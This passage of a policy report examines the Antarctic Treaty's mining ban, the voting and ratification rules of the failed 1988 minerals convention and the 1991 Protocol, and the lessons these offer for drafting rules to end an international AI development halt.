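# Rules for Lifting the Antarctic Mining Ban, and What They Offer for Ending an AI Development Halt

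## The Antarctic Treaty, the mining ban and the question of ending a prohibition

Antarctica has no government and no permanent population. Since 1961 a group of states has managed the continent jointly under the Antarctic Treaty, and since 1998 a supplementary agreement, the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty (the Protocol), has prohibited mining there. The ban has no expiry date, but the Protocol contains a procedure for lifting it, with a waiting period, special majorities and a condition about what must replace the ban. Like the Protocol's drafters, governments drafting an international halt to AI development would face the problem of writing rules for ending a prohibition before anyone knows when, or whether, it should end.

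### Territorial claims and Article IV

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. They were the countries whose scientists had worked in and around Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme. *The Antarctic Treaty*, published by the United Nations in 1961, covers everything south of 60 degrees south latitude. Article I reserves the area for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Article V prohibits nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Article VII lets inspectors from the states that run the treaty system enter any station at any time. Governments still use this right. In January 2026 the United States inspected sites including Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations.

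The Treaty also had to deal with a dispute over territory. Seven of the twelve signatories claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Some of these claims overlap, and one sector is unclaimed. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026), Japan and other countries outside the seven recognise none of the claims. The United States and Russia have made no claims, but the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) states that each maintains a "basis of claim", meaning that it reserves the right to make one later.

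Article IV sets this dispute aside without settling it. Under its first paragraph, joining the Treaty does not make a state give up a claim or a basis for one, and does not affect whether it recognises other states' claims. Under the second, nothing that anyone does in Antarctica while the Treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. If Britain builds a research station on land that Argentina also claims, the station does not strengthen Britain's claim and Argentina concedes nothing by leaving it alone, so both can carry on with research.

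The claimant states have maintained their claims. The UK Government's *UK Antarctic Strategy to 2035* lists effective governance of the "British Antarctic Territory" among its aims, alongside full implementation of the Protocol. According to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, Argentina declared when it ratified the Protocol in 1993 that nothing in the text affects its rights in the region where it has "proclaimed and maintained its sovereignty".

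Mining strains this arrangement far more than science does. A research station can operate without title to the ground beneath it, but a mine requires somebody to grant rights in the deposit, tax the proceeds and police the operator, which are the acts of an owner. Unlike a ban, any rule that permits mining therefore has to resolve, or find a way around, the question of who owns the territory, which Article IV leaves open.

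### Who decides

The Treaty has two classes of member. Consultative Parties make the decisions at a meeting now held annually. The other parties may attend and join the discussion, but they have no part in decision-making, according to The Antarctic Sun, a US Antarctic Program publication. The twelve original signatories hold consultative status unconditionally, but a state that joined later holds it only as long as it shows its interest by "conducting substantial scientific research activity". Article IX gives setting up a station or sending an expedition as examples. Since the Protocol came into force, the Consultative Parties also may not act on a state's application for consultative status until that state has joined the Protocol.

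As of January 2026 the Treaty had 58 parties, of which 29 were Consultative Parties. The Protocol had 42 members on 15 May 2025, according to the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore. They include all 29 Consultative Parties; the other 13 have no vote at the annual meetings. The 26 states that were Consultative Parties when governments adopted the Protocol in 1991 still have that status, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Ukraine have since joined them. Article 25, which governs changes to the Protocol, gives the original 26 special votes that the three newcomers lack.

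The 29 Consultative Parties decide by consensus. A decision passes when no member formally objects, so in practice each member has a veto. At the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, an overwhelming majority supported listing the emperor penguin as a specially protected species, but the proposal failed because China and Russia opposed it, according to Jiji Press's *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*. Applications for consultative status from Canada, Belarus and Türkiye also failed there for lack of consensus, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. These decisions were probably not based on science alone. Daily Maverick's *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026) describes Ukraine blocking Belarus, and China and Russia blocking Canada, in a stalemate that dates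 from Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Requiring consensus tends to keep existing rules in place, because one objector can stop the other 28 parties from tightening protection, as happened with the penguins, or from loosening it. For a ban already in force, the power to block loosening matters more.

Formal amendment of the Treaty is harder still. Article XII requires all the Consultative Parties to agree to an amendment and then ratify it. Under the same article, any Consultative Party could call a review conference once the Treaty had been in force for thirty years, and that conference could approve an amendment by majority vote. But the amendment still binds nobody until every Consultative Party has ratified it. If that has not happened within two years of the parties receiving the text, any party may withdraw by giving two years' notice.

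The thirty years ended in June 1991, a few months before governments adopted the Protocol. Its drafters reused the design, a fixed wait followed by a conference and a right to withdraw if ratification stalls, but they lengthened the wait to fifty years and changed the required majorities.

### The mining ban

Article 7 of the *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1991) reads in full: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." Article 24 does not allow reservations, so a government cannot accept the rest of the Protocol and opt out of the ban.

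The mining ban has no expiry date. The Australian Antarctic Program says it is a common misconception that the ban lasts fifty years and ends in 2048. The fifty years are the period that must pass before a Consultative Party can request a review conference. If nobody requests one, or if the conference changes nothing, the ban continues.

The phrase "any activity relating to" is broad. It covers searching for a deposit as well as digging it up, and it makes no exception for small or careful operations. The exemption for scientific research is less clear. The Protocol's opening list of definitions includes neither "mineral resources" nor "scientific research", and geologists and oil companies use much the same methods. A seismic survey of the rock under the seabed can help to reconstruct the history of the ice sheet, and it can also show where oil might lie. Article 7 permits a survey done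 for the first purpose and prohibits one done for the second, even though the ship, equipment and data may be identical and an inspector on deck cannot see the purpose.

Under the Protocol, parties that disagree about the meaning of Article 7 must first consult one another. If they have not agreed on a way to resolve the dispute after twelve months, any of them can send it to binding settlement before an arbitral tribunal or, where both sides have chosen it, the International Court of Justice. Neither body may rule on matters covered by Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, so a mining case could not decide territorial claims. Research covered by the exemption must still follow the Protocol's other rules, including the requirement to assess its environmental impact before it begins.

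Estimates of what the ban keeps in the ground are old and rough. In May 2024, S&P Global cited a 1992 study by John Kingston of the US Geological Survey, who put recoverable petroleum at around 19 billion barrels of oil and 106 trillion cubic feet of gas. Because Antarctica is a difficult place to work, Kingston thought that fields large enough to be worth developing would hold only about 6 billion barrels and 32 trillion cubic feet. On those figures, the ban's members give up some income, but probably not very much at present, so the Protocol's wording may not fully explain its success.

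### Adoption, ratification and entry into force

A treaty becomes law in stages. Adoption is the vote that fixes the text, but it does not bind any state. Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound, which a government usually gives only after its parliament has approved the treaty or changed domestic law to fit it. Entry into force is when the treaty becomes binding, which happens once the number of states specified in the treaty have ratified it.

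The Protocol itself took more than six years to enter into force. Governments adopted it in Madrid on 4 October 1991, and many signed it the same day, but Article 23 required ratification by all 26 states that were then Consultative Parties. Any one of them could have kept the mining ban from gaining legal force by not ratifying. Spain ratified first, in July 1992. Australia, one of the two governments that had proposed the ban, needed a new statute and then regulations, and it ratified in April 1994. The United States and Russia followed in 1997. Japan ratified last, on 15 December 1997, and the Protocol entered into force thirty days later, on 14 January 1998.

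Annex VI to the Protocol, on liability for environmental emergencies, was adopted in 2005 but was still not in force in April 2026, because it needs acceptance from every state that was a Consultative Party when it was adopted. A decision to lift the mining ban would also need acceptance from states after the conference vote, so the vote alone would not open Antarctica to mining.

### The question for an AI halt

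In this report, an AI halt is an international agreement that prohibits developing AI systems above a stated limit. Negotiators could set the limit by the amount of computation used to train a system, by what the system can do, or by both. Work below the limit would stay lawful, and the use of existing systems might too, depending on the drafting. No such agreement exists as of December 2026, although several have been proposed.

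The rules for ending a halt deserve attention before it begins, because they affect whether states join and how they behave as members. A halt that is too easy to lift protects little. If a bare majority can end it at short notice, or one large state can leave without penalty, developers have good reason to keep their staff and hardware ready to restart work, and each government has reason to suspect the others of preparing to resume. If a halt is too hard to lift, governments may refuse to sign because they expect never to get out, or may sign and then break it once the benefits they are giving up grow large enough. It may also stay in place long after the danger that justified it has passed, because one member finds it convenient to keep objecting to its end.

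Antarctica is a useful case because governments in one treaty system adopted two opposite rules on mining within three and a half years. In June 1988 a special meeting of the Consultative Parties in Wellington adopted a minerals convention that would have allowed mining under permit, but it never entered into force. In October 1991 another special meeting adopted the Protocol, which prohibits mining and sets out what would have to happen before the prohibition could end. The subject, most of the governments and the unsettled dispute over territory were the same, so the two designs can be compared more closely than two treaties from unrelated fields. The comparison with AI is much looser, because nobody was mining Antarctica when governments banned it, whereas AI developers already have customers, investors and data centres.

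## How the 1988 minerals convention would have opened Antarctica to mining

Like the Protocol that replaced it, the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988) started with a ban. Article 3 prohibited all mineral activity that did not follow the convention's own rules. The rest of the text set out how the parties could make exceptions, one area and one mineral at a time. A government that wanted a mine needed an exception for it, but did not have to persuade the other parties to end the whole ban.

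The convention never entered into force, so nobody used its procedure. The most useful guides to how it would have worked are two American studies from when the United States was deciding whether to ratify. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, went through the text stage by stage in its chapter *The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (OTA, 1989). The law professor Bernard Oxman analysed the convention's voting rules for OTA and published a revised version of that study as *Evaluating the Antarctic Minerals Convention* (Oxman, 1989). He called the result of these rules "what amounts to a legally binding moratorium" on exploration and development, with strict conditions for lifting it.

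### Prospecting without permission

A Japanese oil company interested in the seabed of the Ross Sea, off the sector that New Zealand claims, could not have approached the convention's institutions on its own. It would have needed a sponsoring state, which for a private firm meant the state that effectively controlled it and where it was incorporated and managed. The sponsor would have vouched for the company's finances and competence and argued its case in meetings. If the company could not pay in full for damage that better supervision by the sponsor would have prevented, the sponsor would have been liable for the rest. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) noted that a government might find it hard to both supervise a company and speak up for it. It also expected multinational companies to favour sponsors with quick and simple procedures.

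The convention divided mining into prospecting, exploration and development. Prospecting, the search for promising areas, needed no authorisation under Article 37. A Japanese company, for example, could have run seismic surveys, collected samples from the surface and the seabed, and drilled to a depth of 25 metres. Japan would only have had to notify the other governments nine months ahead, describing the work and assessing its likely environmental effects.

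The notice went to the Commission, the convention's main decision-making body. Its core members were the 22 states that held consultative status in November 1988. Other parties could join while they carried out relevant research or sponsored mining. A member that doubted Japan's plans could ask for an explanation and, with five others, call a meeting. The Commission could then restrict or prohibit prospecting through measures that applied to all operators, but only by a three-quarters majority. With 22 members voting, the objectors needed 17 votes, and six votes against were enough to defeat them.

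OTA explained that prospecting was treated lightly because its expected impact was small, no greater than that of similar scientific work. The methods were much the same too, and OTA thought the difference between prospecting and research was "largely a matter of intent". The Protocol's exemption for science raises the same difficulty, as the previous section described, but the distinction mattered less under the convention because both activities were lawful. It mainly affected whether data could be kept private. Scientists had to share their data, while the company could withhold its own for ten years, or longer if Japan certified that the data still had commercial value.

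Prospecting gave the company no right to anything it found. To drill deeper it needed an exploration permit, and nobody could apply for one until the Commission had opened the area.

### Opening an area

Under Article 39, any party could ask the Commission to "identify", or open, an area for a particular mineral. The request had to include the area's exact coordinates and geology, the likely scale and methods of mining, and a detailed assessment of its effects. The Commission had to meet within two months of receiving the request.

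Article 40 then brought in two advisory bodies in which every party had a seat, including those outside the Commission. The Advisory Committee, made up of scientific and technical specialists, had to assess the whole proposal, including the cumulative effects, the probability of accidents and the consequences of not going ahead. A Special Meeting of Parties followed within two months of the committee's report and had 21 days to advise on whether opening the area would be consistent with the convention. Their advice was not binding, but the Commission had to give "special weight" to the Special Meeting's conclusions, and the Advisory Committee's reports were public, so OTA thought the Commission would find an unfavourable opinion hard to ignore.

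Under Article 22, the Commission could open the area only by consensus. If the chairman expected an objection, he had to consult the members and then bring together those most directly interested to seek a compromise. If the objection remained, the area stayed closed.

Members were supposed to judge only whether opening the area would be consistent with the convention, but an objector could have had any motive. Article 22 did not require it to give reasons, and Article 57 barred arbitrators from replacing an institution's judgement with their own. Oxman pointed out that some environmental groups might oppose a proposal, which would give a government a pretext for voting no for other reasons.

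### The judgements that Article 4 required

Article 4 set the standard for all these decisions. No activity could take place without information "adequate to enable informed judgments" about its possible effects. The responsible body then had to judge that the activity would not cause:

- significant adverse effects on air and water quality;
- significant changes in the atmosphere, on land or in the sea;
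- significant changes in the distribution, abundance or productivity of animal or plant populations;
- further jeopardy to endangered or threatened species;
- damage, or a substantial risk of damage, to places of special value for their wildlife, science, history, beauty or wildness;
- significant adverse effects on global or regional climate or weather.

Another paragraph set conditions on technology. Safe equipment and procedures had to be available. Mining also required the capacity to monitor the environment closely enough to detect harm, to change the operation in response, and to respond effectively to accidents. All these judgements had to consider the project together with other mining and other uses of Antarctica.

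These tests put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to mine, since missing information counted against the project. The technology had to exist already, so a promise to develop oil-spill equipment later would not have been enough. Article 4 also set no date, so an area could have stayed closed until somebody knew how to clean up oil under sea ice, at which point it could have become eligible.

The convention's weak point was that it did not define how much harm was "significant" or how much information was "adequate". Beck (1989), in *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, listed the definition of key terms among the open questions about the new treaty, and OTA accepted that governments might settle the definitions politically. Oxman expected that states with no plans to mine would have little reason to resist strict rules at first, and that some might welcome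 anything that slowed the states in the lead. Once a "gold rush" mentality took hold, more of them would see those rules as an obstacle to investment. That is a reason to settle detailed standards early, which the convention's negotiators mostly did not do.

Prospecting also had to meet the Article 4 tests. But because it needed no authorisation, the sponsoring state would in effect have judged whether its own company met them, unless other members objected.

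### The liability protocol

Even with the Ross Sea open, Japan could not have applied for a permit until governments had agreed on who would pay for an accident.

Article 8 made operators strictly liable, so an operator had to pay for the damage it caused even if it was not at fault. This included the cost of cleaning up and a payment if nobody restored the environment. The two defences were an exceptional natural disaster that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and an armed conflict or terrorist attack against which no reasonable precaution would have worked. On OTA's reading, an oil company might well have had to pay for environmental damage after someone else's ship ran into its drilling rig.

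The negotiators could not agree on the rest, including whether to cap liability, where to hear claims and how to cover damage that an operator could not pay for, so they left it to a separate protocol. The Commission had to adopt the protocol by consensus, and states then had to ratify it under the same rule as the convention. Until the protocol was in force for the sponsoring state, Article 8(9) prohibited any application to explore or develop. Prospecting could go ahead in the meantime, and national courts would handle claims.

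This gave every Commission member another veto. A government that opposed Antarctic mining in general could have held up the liability talks indefinitely without having to argue against mining at a particular site, such as the Ross Sea. OTA thought the negotiations might take several years, which now looks optimistic. Even the later Protocol's liability annex, which does not cover mining, has been awaiting ratifications since 2005.

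The convention also set two smaller conditions. The Commission had to adopt general rules on suspending and cancelling mining operations before anyone could apply to explore. Nobody could start work in an area until effective arrangements for inspecting it were in place.

### The Regulatory Committee and its votes

After opening an area, the Commission would have had to set up a Regulatory Committee of four claimant states and six non-claimant states to manage it. New Zealand would have had a seat on the Ross Sea committee by right and could have nominated the other three claimants. The United States and the Soviet Union would have sat on every committee, because each asserted a basis for a territorial claim. At least three of the ten members had to be developing countries. Japan would probably have had one of the remaining seats, since the Commission had to include states whose prospecting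 or research had informed the decision to open the area. Otherwise, Japan would have joined as an extra member while the committee considered its application.

The negotiators avoided the question of who owns Antarctica, which the Antarctic Treaty leaves open. A company's rights in the Ross Sea would come from a committee on which New Zealand had a guaranteed place, so nobody had to decide whether the area belonged to New Zealand. According to OTA, no earlier Antarctic agreement had given claimant states special rights because of their claims. In exchange, the claimants gave up the prospect of exclusive rights to the minerals in their own sectors.

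The committee first had to divide the area into blocks, set fees and write guidelines. Japan could then apply for a block on the company's behalf. If the committee accepted the application in principle, it drew up a management scheme, which was in effect a contract. The scheme covered safety standards, monitoring, insurance, taxes and royalties, the length of the permits and the removal of equipment. Once the committee approved the scheme, it had to issue the exploration permit without delay, and the company gained exclusive rights to the block.

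Approval needed two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a simple majority of the claimants and a simple majority of the non-claimants. With all ten members voting, this meant at least three of the four claimants and four of the six non-claimants. Those seven votes already met the two-thirds requirement, so it added nothing. Two claimants could block a scheme even if the other eight members supported it, and three non-claimants could also block one, because an even split in either group falls short of a majority.

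Abstentions make blocking easier, because a member that abstains does not count as voting. If two of the four claimants abstain, a majority requires both of the others, so either one can block the scheme.

The other decisions had different thresholds. With every member voting, they work out as follows.

| Decision | Body | Needed to pass | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an area | Commission (22) | No formal objection | 1 state |
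| Most other matters of substance | Commission (22) | 17 votes | 6 states |
| Guidelines for an area | Regulatory Committee (10) | 7 votes, including 2 of 4 claimants and 3 of 6 non-claimants | 3 claimants, or any 4 states |
| Management scheme | Regulatory Committee (10) | 7 votes, including 3 of 4 claimants and 4 of 6 non-claimants | 2 claimants or 3 non-claimants |
| Suspending or cancelling a scheme, or fining the operator | Regulatory Committee (10) | 7 votes | Any 4 states |

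Article 51 obliged the committee to suspend an operation that was causing unacceptable harm, but only after seven members had voted that the harm was unacceptable. Four states that wanted the oil could therefore have kept a damaging project running. OTA expected that members would find it hard to agree to cancel a project once work had started, and would more readily agree to change its terms.

The Commission had little power to correct a committee. Within a month of an approval, any committee member or six Commission members could call for a review. The review was limited to whether the approval was consistent with the Commission's decision to open the area and the measures related to it. If the Commission found that the approval was not consistent, it could ask the committee to reconsider but could not overrule it.

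### From exploration to production

If the company found oil, it needed a second permit to produce it. Article 54 required the committee to check whether the company had changed its plans and whether production would have unforeseen effects on the environment. The committee could then amend the management scheme, by the same group majorities required for the original approval.

The text does not make clear what happens if the committee cannot agree on changes. Under Article 54(5), the committee had to issue the permit if it approved changes or if it "does not consider that such modifications are necessary". If a majority wanted stricter spill precautions but two claimants voted against them, this could mean that the committee had not found any changes necessary, so the company would get its permit on the old terms. It could also mean that the committee had made no decision, so the company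 would have to wait.

Oil and mining companies wanted the first reading. They argued that exploration in Antarctica would cost too much unless success led to production, and that another vote could wipe out their investment. Some environmental groups wanted the second, because production could do far more damage than exploratory drilling and they thought the committee should be able to refuse it. OTA thought the two readings differed less than they seemed to, since the committee would already have settled the political concerns and only new environmental ones could arise at this stage. It added that a company might be better off dealing with a new risk before building a production platform than facing a suspension afterwards. OTA still suggested that the Senate attach its own interpretation to any ratification, but conceded that other states and arbitrators could disagree with it. The drafting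 therefore left a serious gap over the committee's power to refuse production.

### Why the United States accepted a veto

The United States had wanted every decision to require less than unanimity, so that no single state could veto it. According to OTA, US negotiators accepted consensus for opening an area on the understanding that the Regulatory Committees would use lower voting thresholds after companies had begun to invest.

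The convention gave minorities of states the most power at the beginning. One state could keep an area closed, and two or three could reject a management scheme, but after that it took seven to stop the work. Before an area opened, a company would have spent little except on surveys. After it had drilled, one hostile government with a veto could make a very large investment worthless, and a company that foresaw this would never drill. This design depends on the decision coming before the investment, which was the case for Antarctic mining in 1988 but is not the case for AI.

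Oxman described a trade-off that applies to any veto rule. A state that wants more power to block has to give other states the same power, which makes it harder for that state to get anything approved. OTA concluded that consensus protected American environmental and scientific interests well but economic interests poorly. No area could open over US objections, but there was no assurance that any area would ever open. A state that wanted an area opened could expect others to ask for something in return, such as a share in the venture or a concession on an unrelated matter.

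OTA and Oxman both considered whether an oil exporter might join the Commission to keep Antarctic oil off the market. They thought the attempt would probably fail, because most members were consumers and would resent the manipulation. OTA thought the same was true for exporters of other minerals, but Oxman was less confident, citing Chile, which exports minerals, claims part of Antarctica and would have had a vote from the start.

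OTA and Oxman also disagreed about what would happen if the West badly needed Antarctic oil and another country refused to open an area. OTA thought that a threat to leave the convention would then be real enough to make the objector give way. Oxman thought the threat was weaker than it seemed. Oil companies need exclusive rights that other governments recognise, and without the convention the obvious source of those rights would be a claimant state. Some claimants might therefore welcome the convention's collapse. Oxman proposed that Congress pass a fallback law in advance, under which the United States would license its own companies throughout Antarctica if it ever had to withdraw. The law was meant to make the threat believable enough that the United States would not have to carry it out. Oxman's argument is stronger, because a threat to leave is believable only if the country making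 it has a good alternative to the convention.

Oxman also compared the permit system with a complete ban. In a serious shortage, a government under enough pressure to risk environmental damage might ignore a ban or withdraw from it, and mining would then begin with no controls. A permit system could allow mining in response to the shortage, and that mining would at least be inspected. Oxman was writing before the Protocol existed, and no such shortage has yet tested its ban.

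A workable way out of a prohibition also has a drawback, because it gives companies a reason to look for something worth extracting, and a company that finds it will press governments to use the way out. OTA expected some prospecting to start fairly soon if the convention entered into force, even with little immediate interest in mining. *Summary, Issues, and Options* (1989), the opening chapter of the same assessment, reported that US companies would have no interest in Antarctic minerals without an established legal regime, and that a major discovery might be less likely if the convention failed.

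### Complaints from environmental groups and industry

Many environmental groups wanted no mining at all. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, which represented a number of them, also objected to how the convention divided power. It wanted the Commission to have the final say on every important decision, because a committee of ten might consist largely of states looking for a deal. OTA replied that a stronger Commission would not necessarily care more about the environment. The Commission also chose the committee's members and set the general rules, and OTA doubted that governments would have accepted a treaty that put all the power in one institution. This reply is fair as an account of the negotiations but does not answer the complaint, because the Commission could ask a committee to reconsider a scheme it had approved but could not reverse the approval.

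The groups also objected to words such as "significant" and "adequate". OTA answered that tighter definitions would have prevented agreement, and that the institutions could define the terms more tightly as cases arose.

Enforcement was a harder problem. Governments would mainly have policed their own operators, as they already policed their own scientists. OTA mentioned a French airstrip near the Dumont d'Urville station. Environmental groups had criticised the airstrip because its site was sensitive, but no other treaty state had the authority to review it. Some people had proposed an international environmental agency for Antarctica, but OTA thought it would be virtually impossible to give one enough independent authority, because policing a territory implies a position on who owns it. OTA still considered the convention an improvement on existing practice, because it defined the parties'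 duties more clearly and made most disputes subject to binding settlement.

Some of industry's complaints were the opposite. The American Mining Congress and the American Petroleum Institute were among those who thought the Commission had too much power. Oil companies were used to negotiating with one government at a time and were daunted by the prospect of satisfying 22. OTA largely conceded this and said some firms might prefer to deal with a single sovereign.

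Companies also disliked that the convention did not specify levies, taxes or royalties, and that the limits on liability would depend on an unwritten protocol. OTA replied that the management scheme would settle most of these terms before a company had to commit large sums, and that uncertainty during prospecting would do it little harm. Some critics added that the system favoured state-owned enterprises over private ones, which OTA thought difficult to prove.

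OTA found the convention "weighted more toward restricting development than assisting it", but concluded that ratification would serve US interests. The American companies that had studied the text generally supported ratification, without much enthusiasm, because they preferred a demanding regime to none. OTA did not expect an Antarctic oilfield or mine for about three decades, if ever, so the companies were giving up little by accepting strict terms.

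### Amendment and withdrawal

Article 64 prohibited amendments for the first ten years after the convention entered into force. After that, any party could propose one, and a meeting to consider it would be held if at least a third of the parties supported the request within twelve months. Adoption required two-thirds of the parties present and voting, or three-quarters for changes to the two advisory bodies. Both also required the votes of all Commission members attending. An adopted amendment could enter into force only after every Commission member had ratified it. A Commission member could therefore block a change by withholding its vote at the meeting or by not ratifying the amendment afterwards.

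Parties outside the Commission had no such protection. If one of them had not ratified an amendment within two years of its entry into force, it would cease to be a party to the convention two years later.

These rules made it equally hard to loosen the convention and to tighten it. A government that later wanted a complete ban would have needed every Commission member to agree, including any sponsoring mines. An amendment also could not affect management schemes that a committee had already approved. After a bad accident, the parties might have agreed on stricter rules for new operations, but existing ones would have continued under their old terms unless seven committee members voted to change them.

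Leaving was much easier, because Article 65 let any party withdraw at any time, without giving a reason, on two years' notice. But the operators a party sponsored lost their rights on the day it left, and the party had to make sure they had met their obligations by then. If Japan had withdrawn because another state kept blocking its requests, the company would have lost its exclusive rights in the Ross Sea and any permit it held.

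## Why the minerals convention failed and a ban replaced it

Governments first agreed to hold back from Antarctic mining in 1977, eleven years before they adopted the minerals convention. At a meeting in London, the Consultative Parties asked their own citizens and companies, and all other states, not to explore for Antarctic minerals or extract them. The restraint was voluntary and temporary. It applied while governments made progress towards agreed rules for mining, and the Protocol later included the same idea that the prohibition lasts until the rules are ready.

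The negotiators of the Antarctic Treaty discussed minerals in 1959 but decided it was too early to cover them. According to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a chapter of the treaty system's handbook, the subject came up again in 1970, when prospecting companies asked about working in the surrounding ocean. Scientists later advised the governments that the environmental risks were great, but not great enough to rule out mining from the start. In 1981, in Buenos Aires, the Consultative Parties agreed to negotiate a mining regime. They first had to work out a paragraph on states' positions on territorial sovereignty.

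Nobody had found a deposit worth mining. As OTA explained in *The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, the governments feared that a major discovery without agreed rules could weaken the whole treaty system. They wanted to settle the rules before anyone had much to gain from breaking them. The talks took six years.

### Article 62 and the power of one claimant

Under Article 62, the convention could enter into force only after 16 of the 20 Consultative Parties that had adopted the text in June 1988 ratified it. Those 16 had to include all seven claimant states, the United States and the Soviet Union. Of the 16, at least 11 had to be developed countries and five developing ones.

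The nine states that had to ratify were seven developed countries and two developing ones, Argentina and Chile. The other seven ratifications had to come from the remaining 11 Consultative Parties, with at least three from developing countries.

| Group | States | Ratifications needed | Refusals enough to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant states | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| United States and Soviet Union | 2 | 2 | 1 |
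| Other Consultative Parties | 11 | 7, including 3 developing countries | At most 5 |

One claimant could therefore keep the convention out of force even if the other 19 states ratified it.

The rule followed from the design of the convention's institutions. OTA pointed out that it guaranteed the participation of every state those institutions needed. A Regulatory Committee for the Australian sector, for example, could not have worked as planned without Australia. Claimants also had a more general reason to insist on the rule. In *Science Diplomacy* (2011), edited by Berkman, Lang and colleagues, Tucker Scully of the US State Department explained that consensus in the treaty system assures each party that the others cannot outvote it on matters affecting sovereignty. A mining treaty that entered into force over a claimant's objection would have broken that assurance.

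Governments had also negotiated the convention as a package, and OTA told Congress that nobody would consider changes. A claimant that disliked one part therefore had to accept that part or block the entire treaty.

### The refusals of 1989

The convention opened for signature on 25 November 1988. By May 1989 five of the seven claimants had signed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Australia Advocates 'Wilderness' Status for Antarctica*. The two that had not signed were Australia and France.

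France was the first to voice doubts about the minerals convention, according to The Strategist's *Antarctic environmental anniversary a reminder that diplomacy is key to regional security*. In April 1989 the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, expressed reservations on television and raised the possibility of renegotiating the text. He also publicly agreed with Jacques Cousteau, the marine explorer and film-maker, that Antarctica should be closed to industry. The French government as a whole took longer to decide.

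Australia moved first. On 22 May 1989, in *Protection of the Antarctic Environment*, Prime Minister Hawke, Foreign Minister Evans and Environment Minister Richardson (1989) announced that Australia would not sign the convention. Their stated reason was that no mining, including oil drilling, should take place in and around "the world's last great wilderness". They conceded that the convention was "very much better than no protective regime of any kind", but thought stronger protection was both desirable and possible. Australia would instead seek a comprehensive environmental convention and explore the idea of an "Antarctic Wilderness Park".

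The refusal created a problem for the 1977 restraint, which by then was due to last until the minerals convention's "timely entry into force". If the convention was never going to take effect, a government could argue that the restraint no longer had a purpose. Hawke and colleagues recognized this and promised major efforts to strengthen and prolong the restraint while they worked for something better, though they did not claim to know how much support they had.

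Two shipping accidents had changed the politics. In January 1989 an Argentine supply ship, the *Bahía Paraíso*, sank near the American Palmer Station and leaked fuel. On 24 March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Australian environmental groups were already pressing Hawke's Labor government, which took pride in its environmental record. According to The Strategist, the Alaskan spill added to the pressure and led the opposition leader, John Howard, to come out against signing the convention. Hawke then risked looking weaker on the environment than his conservative opponents.

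In August 1989 Hawke and Rocard launched a joint campaign for a convention that would ban mining. Hawke (1990) later said in *Antarctic Policy* that the convention would preserve Antarctica "forever" as a nature reserve and a land of science. In a speech published by PM Transcripts, he claimed strong support from Belgium, India, Italy and West Germany.

Other governments did not give up on the convention at once. Britain pressed on with a bill to implement it, and the United States rejected Hawke's proposal when he took it to Washington in June. New Zealand's foreign ministry, whose official record covers the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, lists 16 signatures before the Australian announcement and three after it. China signed in June 1989, and Czechoslovakia and Japan signed in November, just before the deadline. No state ever ratified the convention,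 despite the 19 signatures.

### From Viña del Mar to Madrid

New Zealand's change of position hurt the convention badly. The country had hosted the final negotiations, and its diplomat Christopher Beeby had chaired them. In February 1990 its government set aside ratification and agreed to work with Australia against mining, a decision Hawke (1990) welcomed the same day. Three of the seven claimants were now unwilling to bring the convention into force.

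The US Congress also moved ahead of the president by passing the Antarctic Protection Act, which barred Americans from mining in Antarctica and called for an international agreement to ban mining indefinitely. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 16 November 1990. In his signing statement, Bush (1990) supported a strong environmental agreement but called the act's instructions on negotiations "purely hortatory", meaning that they did not bind him.

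Three days later the Consultative Parties opened a special meeting at Viña del Mar in Chile. They had all agreed to hold it at their regular meeting in Paris in October 1989, which was a success for Australia and France, although agreeing to talk committed nobody to a ban. The governments still wanted different things:

- Australia and France wanted a permanent ban, with Belgium and Italy among their firmest supporters and New Zealand now on their side.
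- Britain had defended the convention and then moved to a moratorium, which it proposed before the Madrid talks as a basis for consensus.
- Japan still supported the convention at Viña del Mar but dropped it before the talks resumed in April 1991.
- The United States accepted a long prohibition but wanted a practicable way to end it.

The Norwegian ambassador Rolf Trolle Andersen gave the Viña del Mar meeting a draft protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, although governments had not yet agreed whether they wanted a protocol or a separate convention. The draft included a provision that could accommodate a mining ban, so delegations could work on waste, wildlife and pollution while they continued to argue about minerals. According to *Protection of the Antarctic Environment*, a chapter of the treaty handbook, the draft greatly eased the later work in Madrid.

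The next session, held in Madrid from 22 to 30 April 1991, produced a nearly complete text that included a mining ban. Governments hoped to adopt it on 23 June, thirty years after the Antarctic Treaty entered into force, when the Treaty would become open to review. A dispute over minerals would have been a bad start to that review. The United Nations was also preparing a large environmental conference for 1992, where other countries might have challenged the right of a small group of states to run Antarctica.

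The ban took only one sentence, which became Article 7, but the negotiators had to clarify what it covered. Ice could be considered a mineral, and icebergs might one day be a source of fresh water. The meeting's Final Act recorded an understanding that harvesting ice was not a mineral activity, so the ban would not apply to it, although the rest of the Protocol would. The Final Act also continued the existing restraint on mining until the Protocol entered into force, which closed, at least politically, the gap left by Australia's refusal.

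### The bargain over how the ban could end

The American delegation described the April text differently than Australia would have. The chief US delegate, Curtis Bohlen, told reporters that it was "not a permanent ban," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Antarctic Mining Ban Gains Ground* (1991). Bohlen said the ban would last at least fifty years and that future generations could then change it.

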